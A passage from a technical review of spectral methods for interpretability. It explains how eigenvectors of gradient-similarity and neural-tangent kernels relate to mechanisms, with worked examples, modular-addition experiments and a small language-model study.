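| 2.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
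| 1.54 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |

The leading eigenvector is positive on all five examples, though much larger on the lists. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.54 separates the lists from the brackets, which have opposite signs. The other three describe differences within a group.

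The opposite signs arise because eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues must be perpendicular. If one of them is positive everywhere, all the others need both positive and negative entries. The signs don't mean that training on brackets makes lists worse, since the cosine between the two is positive. The overall sign is also arbitrary, because multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives an equally valid one.

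Small entries are hard to interpret too. The brackets score 0.16 on the leading eigenvector only because they are slightly similar to the lists. An odd list example, with cosines of about 0.16 to the other lists and zero to the brackets, would get about the same score. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* therefore calls for both a block structure and entries safely away from zero for a group's real members.

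### The common mode and centring

An eigenvector whose entries all have the same sign, like the leading one here, is a *common mode*. It shows what the examples share rather than what separates them. If every entry of a similarity matrix is positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the leading eigenvector is a common mode. Real gradient-similarity matrices usually have some negative entries, so the theorem doesn't apply, but a small positive similarity between most pairs is often enough to produce a common mode.

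Loss gradients can't have a common mode at a minimum of the training loss, because the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero there. In the matrix for the whole training set, a vector of ones is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are perpendicular to it, so the entries of each add up to zero and can't all have the same sign. A common mode can return if one divides the gradients by their lengths, keeps only the well-predicted examples, or uses gradients of the outputs instead of the loss.

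*Centring* removes whatever all the examples have in common by subtracting the average gradient from each gradient. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, gives the equivalent operation on the matrix, which doesn't require the gradients themselves:

$$K_c = \Big(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)\, K\, \Big(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big),$$

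where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of $n$ ones. In other words, subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole matrix.

For the five examples, centring changes the eigenvalues to 1.76, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The leading eigenvector now separates the two groups, with 0.37 on each list and −0.55 on each bracket. The eigenvalues add up to 2.56 instead of 5, so the average gradient accounted for almost half of the original total.

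Centring isn't the same as discarding the leading eigenvector. Honeine shows that the squared length of the average gradient is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \lambda_i \,(\mathbf{1}^\top u_i)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}^\top u_i$ is the sum of the entries of eigenvector $u_i$. In this example, 88% comes from the common mode and 12% from the eigenvector that separates the groups, so centring removes part of both. Honeine also proves that the old and new eigenvalues interlace: the largest eigenvalue after centring must lie between the two largest from before, as 1.76 lies between 2.66 and 1.54.

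Centring has some drawbacks. It changes the similarity between a list and a bracket from 0.1 to −0.35, although training on one still helps the other slightly. It leaves one fewer eigenvector than there are groups, so two groups share a single eigenvector. It also completely removes any mechanism that every example uses equally. Sometimes a researcher wants to find this shared part. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), for example, studies how defensive training changes a language model's gradients, and leaves the changes uncentred to find their main directions. Centred analysis would describe only how examples differ from the average change.

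Whether a similarity matrix is already centred can depend on the network or the similarity measure. *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (2019) shows that the output-gradient matrix is centred automatically when the network's last layer subtracts each output's average over the data. Loss covariance subtracts each example's average loss over many perturbations of the weights, not the average over examples, so it can still have a common mode if most perturbations raise or lower all the losses together.

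### Equal eigenvalues

As the cosines in the two-weight model showed, equal eigenvalues determine only the *eigenspace*, the set of all combinations of their eigenvectors, and not the individual eigenvectors. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* notes that software will return some perpendicular pair from this space, and that which pair it returns often depends on the implementation.

An exact tie is unlikely in real data, but a near tie can be just as confusing. Suppose there were three brackets as well as three lists, with cosines of 0.8 within each group and 0.01 between the groups. The two largest eigenvalues would be 2.63 and 2.57. The first eigenvector would have equal positive entries everywhere, and the second would be positive on the lists and equally negative on the brackets. Neither picks out a single group, even though the groups are almost perpendicular.

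The amount of mixing depends on the similarity between the groups relative to the difference between their eigenvalues. In the five-example matrix, the eigenvalues of the separate groups differ by 1, and the similarity of 0.1 turns the leading eigenvector about 13° away from the lists. With two equal groups, any nonzero similarity turns it by 45°.

The groups are still easy to recover from both eigenvectors together. On a plot with one eigenvector on each axis, all the lists fall on one point and all the brackets on another. This is why Lin compares entire eigenspaces, rather than single eigenvectors, with the features a network uses for modular addition.

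### Overlapping mechanisms

Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues must be perpendicular, but the sets of examples that use two mechanisms can overlap. Suppose five examples have these gradients in a model with two weights, each of which is a mechanism:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Examples 1, 2 and 3 use the first weight, and examples 3, 4 and 5 use the second. The top two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 2, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and (1, 1, 0, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 2. They can't be (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), which would separate the two mechanisms, because those vectors both include example 3 and so aren't perpendicular. Example 3, the only one that uses both mechanisms, scores highest on the leading eigenvector. Researchers commonly interpret an eigenvector by looking only at its top-scoring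 examples, and here they would start with the least typical one.

This problem can occur without tied eigenvalues or shared weights. Here, one eigenvalue is twice the other, and the mechanisms occupy perpendicular directions, with a single polygenic example linking them. If the mechanisms' directions overlap, the problem occurs even without polygenic examples. For example, when equal numbers of unit gradients point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the eigenvectors in weight space point along the sum and difference of those directions and match neither.

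Adding the two eigenvectors of the five examples and halving the result gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which marks the examples that use the first mechanism. The information about which examples share a mechanism is therefore still in the span of the leading eigenvectors, but the matrix doesn't show which combinations to take. Choosing them requires a further assumption, such as that each example uses only a few mechanisms, or that a mechanism never contributes negatively.

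### Noise and the gap between eigenvalues

Every practical similarity matrix contains some noise, whether from random projection, from sampling the weights or from the choice of examples. The effect on an eigenvector depends on how far its eigenvalue is from the neighbouring ones. Davis and Kahan proved the standard result in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to use. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between the true eigenvector $j$ and its noisy estimate, then

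$$\sin\theta_j \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|E\|}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\; \lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

Here $E$ is the noise matrix, and $\|E\|$ is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The denominator is the gap between eigenvalue $j$ and its nearest neighbour in the noiseless matrix.

Suppose the five-example matrix has noise of size 0.1. The two largest eigenvalues differ by 1.11, so the leading eigenvector can turn by at most about 10°, and the same limit applies to the second eigenvector. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.4 could turn by any angle, because the nearest other eigenvalue is only 0.2 away, which makes the upper bound on the sine of its angle of rotation 1.

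With three lists and three brackets, the gap between the two leading eigenvalues is 0.06, so the same noise could mix their eigenvectors completely. But the next eigenvalue is 0.2, far below both, so Yu and colleagues' corresponding theorem for groups of eigenvectors limits the rotation of the space the two eigenvectors span to about 7°. Repeating the experiment might give two quite different eigenvectors each time, even though the space they span would hardly change.

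These are worst-case limits, and random noise often does less damage, but the limits aren't wildly pessimistic. In a two-by-two example from Yu and colleagues, the limit is exactly twice the real value.

In large matrices, a high eigenvalue does not guarantee a stable eigenvector. Suppose random projection adds noise of size 3, as in the earlier example with 10,000 gradients, and one eigenvalue is 200. If the nearest other eigenvalue is 100, the sine of the angle between the eigenvectors with and without noise is at most 0.06, but if it is 196, the theorem gives no limit. It is therefore worth recomputing the eigenvectors with a different random projection, or on a different half of the examples, before interpreting them one by one.

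### Eigenvalues as learning speeds

Eigenvalues also have a meaning in terms of training. Suppose a network has one output, its loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and its empirical neural tangent kernel $K$ stays constant. After one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the vector $r$ of errors on the training examples becomes

$$r \;\leftarrow\; (I - \eta K)\, r.$$

The part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so after $t$ steps a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ remains. If the five-example matrix were such a kernel and $\eta$ were 0.1, removing 90% of each part of the error would take this many steps:

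| What the eigenvector describes | Eigenvalue | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| What all the examples share | 2.66 | 8 |
| The difference between lists and brackets | 1.54 | 14 |
| The difference between the two brackets | 0.4 | 57 |
| Differences among the lists | 0.2 | 114 |

The network would first learn what the examples have in common, then how the groups differ, and finally what distinguishes individual examples. This is the most appealing argument for looking at leading eigenvectors, because it connects them to what a network learns easily.

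The eigenvalue is only half of the story, however. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, show that for any loss, one small training step changes the outputs along eigenvector $u_j$ by

$$-\eta\,\lambda_j\,(u_j^\top \nabla L),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the outputs have no error along $u_j$, nothing happens along it, however large its eigenvalue. The formula also describes only the next step from the current weights. To get a learning order for all of training, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues must stay roughly constant, which they don't do in networks that learn features.

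A small example shows how misleading the final eigenvalues can be. Take a model with output $a_1w_1x_1 + a_2w_2x_2$, where the right answer is always $x_1$ and the two inputs are uncorrelated. Its kernel is

$$K(x,x') = (a_1^2+w_1^2)\,x_1x_1' + (a_2^2+w_2^2)\,x_2x_2'.$$

If all four weights start at 0.01, both coefficients are 0.0002, so the initial kernel weights both inputs equally. Training raises $a_1$ and $w_1$ to 1 and barely changes the other two weights. The coefficient for $x_1$ is then 2, about 10,000 times the coefficient for the other input. This large eigenvalue is a result of the model learning to use $x_1$, so it can't explain why the model learned to use it.

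Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, studied this effect in two-layer linear networks with small initial weights. In the first phase of training, the kernel's eigenvectors turn towards the target function while the loss hardly changes. In the second, the kernel mostly grows in scale, and the loss falls. They found the same pattern in a nonlinear network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The kernel had aligned with the labels by about $t = 50$, but the loss didn't start to fall appreciably until about $t = 300$. The final kernel predicted the trained network's outputs well, but the initial kernel did not.

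So even in a network that learns features, the final kernel can describe the finished function well. But Atanasov and colleagues had rescaled their images so that the pixels varied equally in every direction. Without such rescaling, the eigenvectors have to keep changing while the loss falls, and the final kernel describes the network less well. Text is not rescaled in this way, and most language models train with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. For a trained language model, it is safer to interpret a leading eigenvector as showing which outputs a small change to the weights would now affect most, not what the model learned first.

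### Alignment with labels

Early studies of trained kernels mostly compared their leading eigenvectors with the correct labels. A common measure of alignment, which Atanasov and colleagues use, is

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|_F\,\|y\|^2},$$

where $y$ is the vector of labels and $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $K$. The alignment is 1 if $K$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue and $y$ is its eigenvector. If the label is +1 for lists and −1 for brackets, the alignment of the five-example matrix is 0.63. Centring both the matrix and the labels raises it to 0.96, because the common mode no longer counts against it.

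Baratin and colleagues trained a network to decide whether points in a square lay inside a disc. The leading eigenvectors didn't show the disc's circular boundary at the start, but they did after enough training. The spectrum also became more concentrated, as the twentieth eigenvalue fell from 1.5% of the largest to 0.2%. In a larger image classifier with ten classes, the top 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues came to account for more than 70% of the total, and the kernel's centred alignment with the labels rose during training.

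They also replaced many of the training labels with random ones. While the network's accuracy on new images was improving, its kernel aligned much better with the correct labels of test images than with the partly random labels of its training images. This is decent evidence that the kernel reflected patterns in the images and not just the labels the network was trained to reproduce.

In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan explains the large eigenvalues of matrices over weights, such as the Hessian and the Fisher matrix, in classifiers with $C$ equally common classes. These matrices often have one very large eigenvalue, then $C-1$ smaller ones, then about $C^2$ smaller still, and finally a continuous bulk. Papyan removed possible causes one at a time and checked which eigenvalues disappeared. The largest came from the average gradient over all examples,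 and the next $C-1$ came from differences between the classes' average gradients. The five-example matrix has the same pattern for $C = 2$, with a common mode followed by one eigenvector that separates the groups.

Papyan concludes that researchers should study the class averages directly rather than eigenvalues. The averages exist even when they are too small to stand out in the spectrum, or when there are more classes than the layer has dimensions. This is good advice for anyone who already knows the groups, but it doesn't help find unknown mechanisms. Researchers can still apply it once an eigenvector has suggested a group, by comparing that group's average gradient with the averages of other groups.

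These results show that leading directions often contain information about the task. The results are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because examples with the same label have similar error signals even if the network solves them differently.

### Gradient spectra in language models

In language models, the leading directions seem to depend heavily on what is frequent. *Spectra* (2026) examined the gradients of LLaMA3-8B. Correcting the loss for frequency selectively weakened the largest components of the gradient, while shuffling the tokens within each sentence strengthened them. Both effects quickly vanished among the smaller components. These were gradients of whole batches, so the result doesn't directly describe an example-by-example matrix, but it is what we would expect from the block formula.

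Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*) tested whether gradient similarity follows the content of a question or the form of its answer. They took five benchmarks, on subjects such as trivia, school mathematics and code, and wrote the questions in seven answer formats, which fell into three classes: true-or-false judgements, a choice of four options, and structured text. They compared the gradients for the answers, excluding the embedding and unembedding weights. After correcting for noise in individual gradients, they found a cosine of about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different classes of format.

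The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early in pretraining onwards. Kim and colleagues didn't compute eigenvectors, but four of the seven formats were multiple choice, so the block formula suggests that a matrix of all the examples would probably have a leading eigenvector for multiple choice, not for mathematics or trivia.

Choosing a letter from four options may well use its own mechanism, shared by every subject, so this result isn't necessarily a failure. But someone studying mathematical reasoning is probably looking for a different mechanism, which this one could hide. The experiment also used one gradient for each complete answer, so it can't rule out clearer differences between subjects at the level of single tokens.

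One response is to reduce the influence of the dominant directions. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) argues that without a correction, high-curvature directions dominate any decomposition of the gradients and obscure differences in meaning. It therefore divides each gradient's component along a direction by roughly the square root of the curvature there, then looks for sparse components instead of eigenvectors. Switching away from eigenvectors makes sense because the correction brings the leading eigenvalues closer together, much as a weak Gaussian pull does in the loss kernel.

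Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, use only the eigenvalues. They stack the gradients of whole validation sequences and compute the singular values of the stack, whose squares are the eigenvalues of the gradient-similarity matrix. They use these, together with the spectra of activations, to tell whether a design change makes a language model learn more from each token or merely run faster. Their models have up to 3.57 billion weights. The concentration of the gradient spectrum varied with the weight matrix they examined, although their broader conclusions did not. The spectrum shows how concentrated the gradients are in a few directions, but finding out what those directions do requires examining the eigenvectors.

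## Eigenvectors in models that learn modular addition, and in a small language model

One way to test whether leading eigenvectors reveal mechanisms is to compute them for a network whose mechanism is already known. Networks that do modular addition are good candidates because researchers have worked out their algorithm in detail. Lin's study (2025, revised 2026) of the eNTK, the kernel made from gradients of a network's outputs, starts with two such networks and then moves on to a small language model, for which there is no known answer to check the eigenvectors against.

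### Adding with waves

Adding modulo 29 is like adding hours on a clock face with 29 hours. Twenty plus 15 is 35, which is one full turn and 6 more, so the answer is 6. A network can therefore represent a number $a$ as the position of a clock hand, which has two coordinates:

$$\cos(2\pi k a/29) \quad\text{and}\quad \sin(2\pi k a/29).$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of turns the hand makes as $a$ runs through all 29 numbers. Each coordinate is a wave when plotted against $a$, and these waves are called *Fourier features*. Frequencies above 14 add nothing new, because $29-k$ gives the same cosine as $k$ and the same sine with its sign flipped.

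Waves are useful because multiplying them adds their angles. If $\theta = 2\pi k/29$, then

$$\cos\theta a\,\cos\theta b - \sin\theta a\,\sin\theta b = \cos\theta(a+b).$$

The network still has to turn the position of the hand into an answer. It gives each possible answer $q$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-q)/29\big).$$

Every term is 1 when $q$ is the right answer. With all 14 frequencies, the right answer scores 14 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. With a single frequency, the right answer would still come first, but only narrowly, scoring 1 while the best wrong answers score 0.98. With the two frequencies 1 and 12, the gap is already comfortable, as the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1.38.

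According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier studies found this structure in the weights of trained networks, where many hidden units have input and output weights concentrated on the same frequency.

### A network with one hidden layer

Lin's first network is an MLP with one hidden layer of 512 units. Its input is a list of 58 numbers, all zero except for a 1 marking $a$ and a 1 marking $b$. Each hidden unit adds its weight for $a$ to its weight for $b$ and squares the result. The output layer combines the squares into a score for each of the 29 answers. Lin trained the network on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. The network learned these pairs first, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs then jumped from 0% to 100% between about epochs 75 and 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

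In this network, squaring does the job of multiplying. For a hidden unit whose weights follow a cosine,

$$(\cos\theta a + \cos\theta b)^2 = \cos^2\theta a + \cos^2\theta b + \cos\theta(a+b) + \cos\theta(a-b).$$

The network needs the wave over the sum, $a+b$. The wave over the difference, $a-b$, is a by-product. The waves have different starting points in different hidden units, so the unneeded terms mostly cancel in the output layer.

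Lin computed the eNTK of the trained network separately for each answer and averaged the eigenvalues. The averages formed two blocks of 56, with a sharp drop after each. Each block may correspond to two families of waves, because 14 cosines and 14 sines over any one quantity make 28 waves, exactly half of 56.

To check whether the waves were there, Lin took the inner product of every eigenvector in a block with every wave in a family (all scaled to length 1), squared the results and added them up. The score is 28 if the whole family lies inside the block. Random directions should score about $28 \times 56/841 \approx 1.86$, and the random control was close to that.

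| | Waves over $a$ | Waves over $a+b$ | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First block** | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| **Second block** | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The first block also contains the waves over $b$, and the second also contains the waves over $a-b$. Two families fill each block almost completely, so the mismatched families score even lower than random vectors.

These scores are impressive but less specific than they look. Together, the 28 waves over $a$ can reproduce any function of $a$ whose values average to zero. A score near 28 therefore shows that the block contains the functions of $a$ alone, but not that the network represents $a$ with waves. Likewise, a function of $a+b$ modulo 29 is a function of the right answer, and earlier studies had found that trained kernels align with the right answers.

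The waves over $a-b$ are probably the best evidence of a mechanism in this experiment. The answer doesn't depend on $a-b$, so we wouldn't expect these waves from a kernel that reflected only the labels. A network that multiplies waves by squaring their sum would automatically produce waves over $a-b$.

The 56 eigenvalues in a block are nearly equal, so the individual eigenvectors are arbitrary mixtures. In an earlier version of the paper, Lin unmixed the first block by finding the combinations that change least when $a$ or $b$ goes up by 1. This produced waves sorted by frequency. However, the smoothest functions on a circle are always waves, so this procedure would find them in any space that contains every function of $a$ alone and every function of $b$ alone.

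Single eigenvectors can match single features when the features differ in importance. Lin's blog post on the early results, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, describes a toy network that compresses 50 features, each 0.8 times as important to the loss as the one before. The leading eigenvectors lined up with individual features after a rescaling that accounted for the features' importance.

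### The block that exists before training

The first block is present before the network has learned anything. Lin explains this from the formula for the kernel. For one answer $c$, the part that comes from the first layer's weights is

$$K_c(x,x') = 4\,(x\cdot x')\sum_h v_{hc}^2\; z_h(x)\,z_h(x'),$$

where $z_h(x)$ is the value that hidden unit $h$ squares and $v_{hc}$ is the weight from that unit to answer $c$. The factor $x \cdot x'$ doesn't depend on the weights at all. It counts the numbers that two examples have in common in the same position: 2 if the examples are identical, 1 for a pair like 3 + 5 and 3 + 9, and 0 for most pairs.

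With random initial weights, the product $z_h(x)z_h(x')$ is also proportional to this count on average. The first layer's kernel is then roughly proportional to the count squared, which is 4 for an example with itself, 1 for two examples that share one number, and 0 otherwise. One can work out the eigenvalues of that matrix by hand:

| Eigenvectors | How many | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every example | 1 | 60 |
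| Functions of $a$ alone or $b$ alone, averaging to zero | 56 | 31 |
| Everything else | 784 | 2 |

For instance, some eigenvectors have entries that depend only on $a$ and add up to zero. An example contributes 4 times its own entry, and the 28 others with the same $a$ contribute 28 times that entry. The 28 others with the same $b$ have all the other values of $a$, so they contribute minus that entry. The total is $4 + 28 - 1 = 31$ times the example's entry. On average, the second layer's part of the kernel also depends only on the shared numbers, so it has the same three groups of eigenvectors.

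This simple calculation reproduces the block of 56, along with a single larger eigenvalue, which Lin also reports. The block exists because the network has a separate set of weights for each input number and the data include every pair. An experimenter who computed the kernel only after training could easily have mistaken the block for something the network had learned, and taken the overlap of 27.54 out of 28 as proof. Computing the same matrix for an untrained copy would have prevented this mistake.

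Lin is more hopeful and concludes that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features before training. But the initial block singles out functions of one number and doesn't favour waves over any other such functions. Similarly, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* points out that although Fourier features can represent modular addition, this doesn't imply that training has to find them.

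The prediction does have some basis, though. Modular addition is unchanged if we add 1 to every value of $a$ and to every answer, and waves are the natural building blocks for problems with this kind of symmetry. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained a learning method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. It also grokked modular arithmetic, and the features it learned were made of blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvectors of such a block are waves. So the symmetry of the task may well favour waves regardless of the learning method. The eNTK at the start of training inherits approximately the same symmetry from the data.

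### What changes during grokking

Unlike the first block, the second comes from training. Its overlap with the waves over $a+b$ was small at the start and rose smoothly until about the end of the grokking period. The rise was steepest, at least locally, around epoch 75, just as accuracy on new pairs began to improve.

In the earlier version, Lin also looked at the individual waves. The eigenvectors began to line up with them well before grokking and continued to do so afterwards, with no special change at grokking itself, but the eigenvalues of the second block jumped. Networks trained on addition modulo 19, 23 and 31 also had one block before grokking and a second one after it.

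A gradual change in direction and a sudden change in size would fit other work on grokking. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) divides grokking in two-layer networks into three stages, in which a rough Fourier representation becomes a clean one as weight decay removes the frequencies the network doesn't use. If that is right, the waves should be visible in the eigenvectors before the network gets new sums right, as they were here. Someone who watches only the eigenvalues may then see an abrupt transition where the eigenvectors show a gradual one.

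### A transformer with two key frequencies

Lin's second network is a one-layer transformer that reads the three tokens $a$, $b$ and "=". It allows a sharper test because it uses only a few *key frequencies*, which vary with the random seed. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) studies a similar transformer that adds modulo 113 with five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In Lin's main run, which again used $p = 29$, the key frequencies were 1 and 12. The eigenvectors therefore have to match four particular waves, two cosines and two sines, instead of a family of 28 that covers every possible function.

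The network first represents the two inputs as waves at the key frequencies. The attention and MLP layers then combine these into waves over $a+b$, and the last steps compare the sum with each possible answer. The "input waves" in the table below are $\cos\theta a + \cos\theta b$ and $\sin\theta a + \sin\theta b$, and the "sum waves" are $\cos\theta(a+b)$ and $\sin\theta(a+b)$. Lin computed a separate kernel for each group of weights and compared its leading five eigenvectors with these waves. Two of the layers also have a score for the next four eigenvectors. The maximum score is 4.

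| Weights | Eigenvectors | Input waves | Sum waves | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output) | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MLP input | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| MLP output | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| MLP output | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.14 |
| Unembedding | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 0.14 |
| Unembedding | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Waves at the frequencies the network doesn't use are a harder control than random vectors, and the scores already show that they match the eigenvectors much less well than the key frequencies do. Five eigenvectors can have a total overlap of at most 5 with any set of perpendicular directions. The key frequencies account for at least 3.86 of that, which leaves at most about 1.14 for all the other frequencies together. Lin suspects that the fifth direction is mostly a common mode.

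The order across layers also makes sense, with input waves leading in the attention and MLP weights and sum waves leading in the unembedding, where the network needs them to choose an answer. Waves over the difference, which filled half of a block in the MLP, scored 0.04 or less in every row. The eigenvectors reflect the different algorithms that the two networks use to solve the same problem.

However, the eigenvectors in the last four rows of the table are the same as those from a principal component analysis of the activations without subtracting the mean. Lin's formulas show that the unembedding's kernel for one answer is the inner product of two examples' final hidden vectors. For the MLP's output weights, the kernel is a constant times the inner product of the MLP's hidden activations. Only the attention and MLP input rows test whether gradients provide information that activations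 don't.

Lin repeated the experiment with four more seeds, stopping each run after 4,000 epochs. The number of key frequencies ranged from two to four, and in 22 of 24 comparisons the eigenvectors covered more than half of the expected waves. The match was best in the run that got every test example right, where the eigenvectors for the attention weights covered 3.73 of the 4 expected waves. In a run that had reached only 67% accuracy, those for the attention weights covered 5.03 of 8. The eigenvalues did not reliably show sharp drops in these runs, so they wouldn't always have been enough to tell how many eigenvectors to look at.

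### Nouns and verbs in Gemma-3-270M

A language model has no known list of true features, so Lin used grammar as a substitute. The examples were 1,024 contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for children. An automatic procedure labelled the word after each context with its part of speech and details such as past tense or plural. For example, one context ends with a pear falling "from the", and the next word, "tree", is labelled as a noun.

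For each layer of Gemma-3-270M, Lin computed the leading 25 eigenvectors of the eNTK by Lanczos iteration. As in the loss-kernel experiments, Lin used ROC-AUC to measure how well each eigenvector separated contexts with a given label from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The baseline was 25 principal components of the model's activations, the directions in which the activations vary most.

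The best eigenvector beat the best principal component on all but one of the labels. Lin then drew three new samples of contexts, which give a better idea of how reliable the advantage is. Some of the scores were:

| Next word | Eigenvectors, three samples | Principal components, three samples |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.91, 0.90 |
| Verb | 0.93, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.92, 0.91, 0.91 |
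| Past tense | 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.95 |
| Pronoun | 0.86, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.78, 0.74, 0.79 |
| Punctuation | 0.89, 0.85, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.86, 0.86 |

The eigenvectors did better than the baseline in 36 of 41 comparisons across all the labels, by about 0.03 on average. The baseline did better twice on punctuation and once each on conjunctions such as "and", the third person and plurals. The advantage is consistent but small, and principal components are not a very strong baseline, because activations can vary little along a feature that the network computes well, as the experiment with easy and hard features showed.

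Each of these scores is also the highest among many eigenvectors. Gemma-3-270M has 18 layers, so 25 eigenvectors per layer give up to 450 candidates for every label. If all 450 were random and independent, the best would still score about 0.67 on a label with 30 examples and about 0.57 on one with 200. Thirty is the fewest examples Lin allowed for grammatical details such as tense. Chance therefore can't explain a score of 0.97, and the baseline's score was also the best of the same number of candidates.

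Selection matters more for how one would use the method. The best eigenvector for nouns was in layer 16 in two of the new samples and in layer 12 in the third. For verbs it was in layers 12, 16 and 14. These may all be versions of the same feature, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Lin also needed the labels to find the right eigenvector. Someone looking for unknown mechanisms would have 450 lists of scores and no indication of which to read first or whether a given list means anything.

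The choice of text makes the task fairly easy. In children's stories, "the" usually comes before a noun, so an eigenvector that responded only to whether the last word was "the" would do well on nouns. The labels also describe the next word, which the model is trained to predict. An eigenvector that separates nouns from other words may therefore mostly reflect similar outputs, even if the model produces them in different ways. More varied text, and labels that describe the context instead of the next word, would make the test more convincing.

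An even better test would be to move Gemma's weights along the partner direction of the noun eigenvector and see whether its predictions of nouns change more than its other predictions. Without such a test, the result is only a correlation between eigenvectors and grammar. The modular transformer would be a good place to start because the correct outcome is known. Disrupting the direction for frequency 12 should leave the network with only frequency 1, which barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong answers.

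### One algorithm, graded scores

In the earlier example with lists and brackets, the leading eigenvectors separated two groups of examples that relied on different mechanisms. In modular addition, the network solves all the sums with one algorithm, and the eigenvectors correspond to parts of that algorithm that every example uses.

The scores are correspondingly gradual. On a sum wave with frequency 1, examples with the answer 0 score highest, those with 1 and 28 score slightly lower, and those with 14 and 15 score lowest. With frequency 12, the highest-scoring answers are 0, then 12 and 17, then 5 and 24. Someone interpreting this eigenvector from its top examples would probably dismiss it as noise, although it represents half of the transformer's method.

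The same waves show why similarity is a poor guide to shared mechanisms in this case. If the kernel gives the cosine and the sine of a frequency equal weight, their contribution to the similarity of two examples with answers $s$ and $s'$ is proportional to

$$\cos\theta s\,\cos\theta s' + \sin\theta s\,\sin\theta s' = \cos\theta(s-s').$$

The similarity ranges from 1 for examples with the same answer to −0.99 for the most distant ones. Two sums can use exactly the same weights in the same way and still have strongly negative similarity.

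A clustering algorithm would still divide these examples. Plotting each example's score on the cosine against its score on the sine places the 29 answers evenly around a circle, and an algorithm asked for five clusters would cut that circle into five arcs at arbitrary points. The transformer that learned both addition and division did give separate clusters, but those corresponded to two tasks with different tokens. It therefore makes sense to plot the leading eigenvectors against each other before clustering. Separate clumps suggest groups of examples, while a ring or a continuous band suggests a single computation that varies smoothly from one example to the next.

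## Leading directions of loss covariance in small language models

Grammar was a proxy for the unknown features of Gemma-3-270M. Induction is a better test because researchers have identified the attention heads that perform it in some very small language models. If leading eigenvectors reveal mechanisms, one of them should identify both these heads and the examples that depend on them.

### Susceptibilities

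The loss kernel compares examples with each other. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead compare each example with each part of the network. The *susceptibility* of a component $C$, such as an attention head, to an example A is

$$\chi_C(A) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\,L(w) - L(w^*),\;\; \ell_A(w) - L(w)\,\big],$$

where $L$ is the average loss and the perturbations change only the weights of $C$. The first quantity is the damage that a perturbation does to the average loss. The second is the loss on A relative to the average. Baker and colleagues sample the weights with SGLD, as for the loss kernel, but they need a separate run for every head.

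Suppose three perturbations of a head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the relative loss on A rises by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Perturbing the head raises the loss on A more than the average loss, so the head presumably helps to predict A. Baker and colleagues call this *expression*. They call a positive susceptibility *suppression*, meaning that the head makes the correct token less likely, perhaps by making another one more likely.

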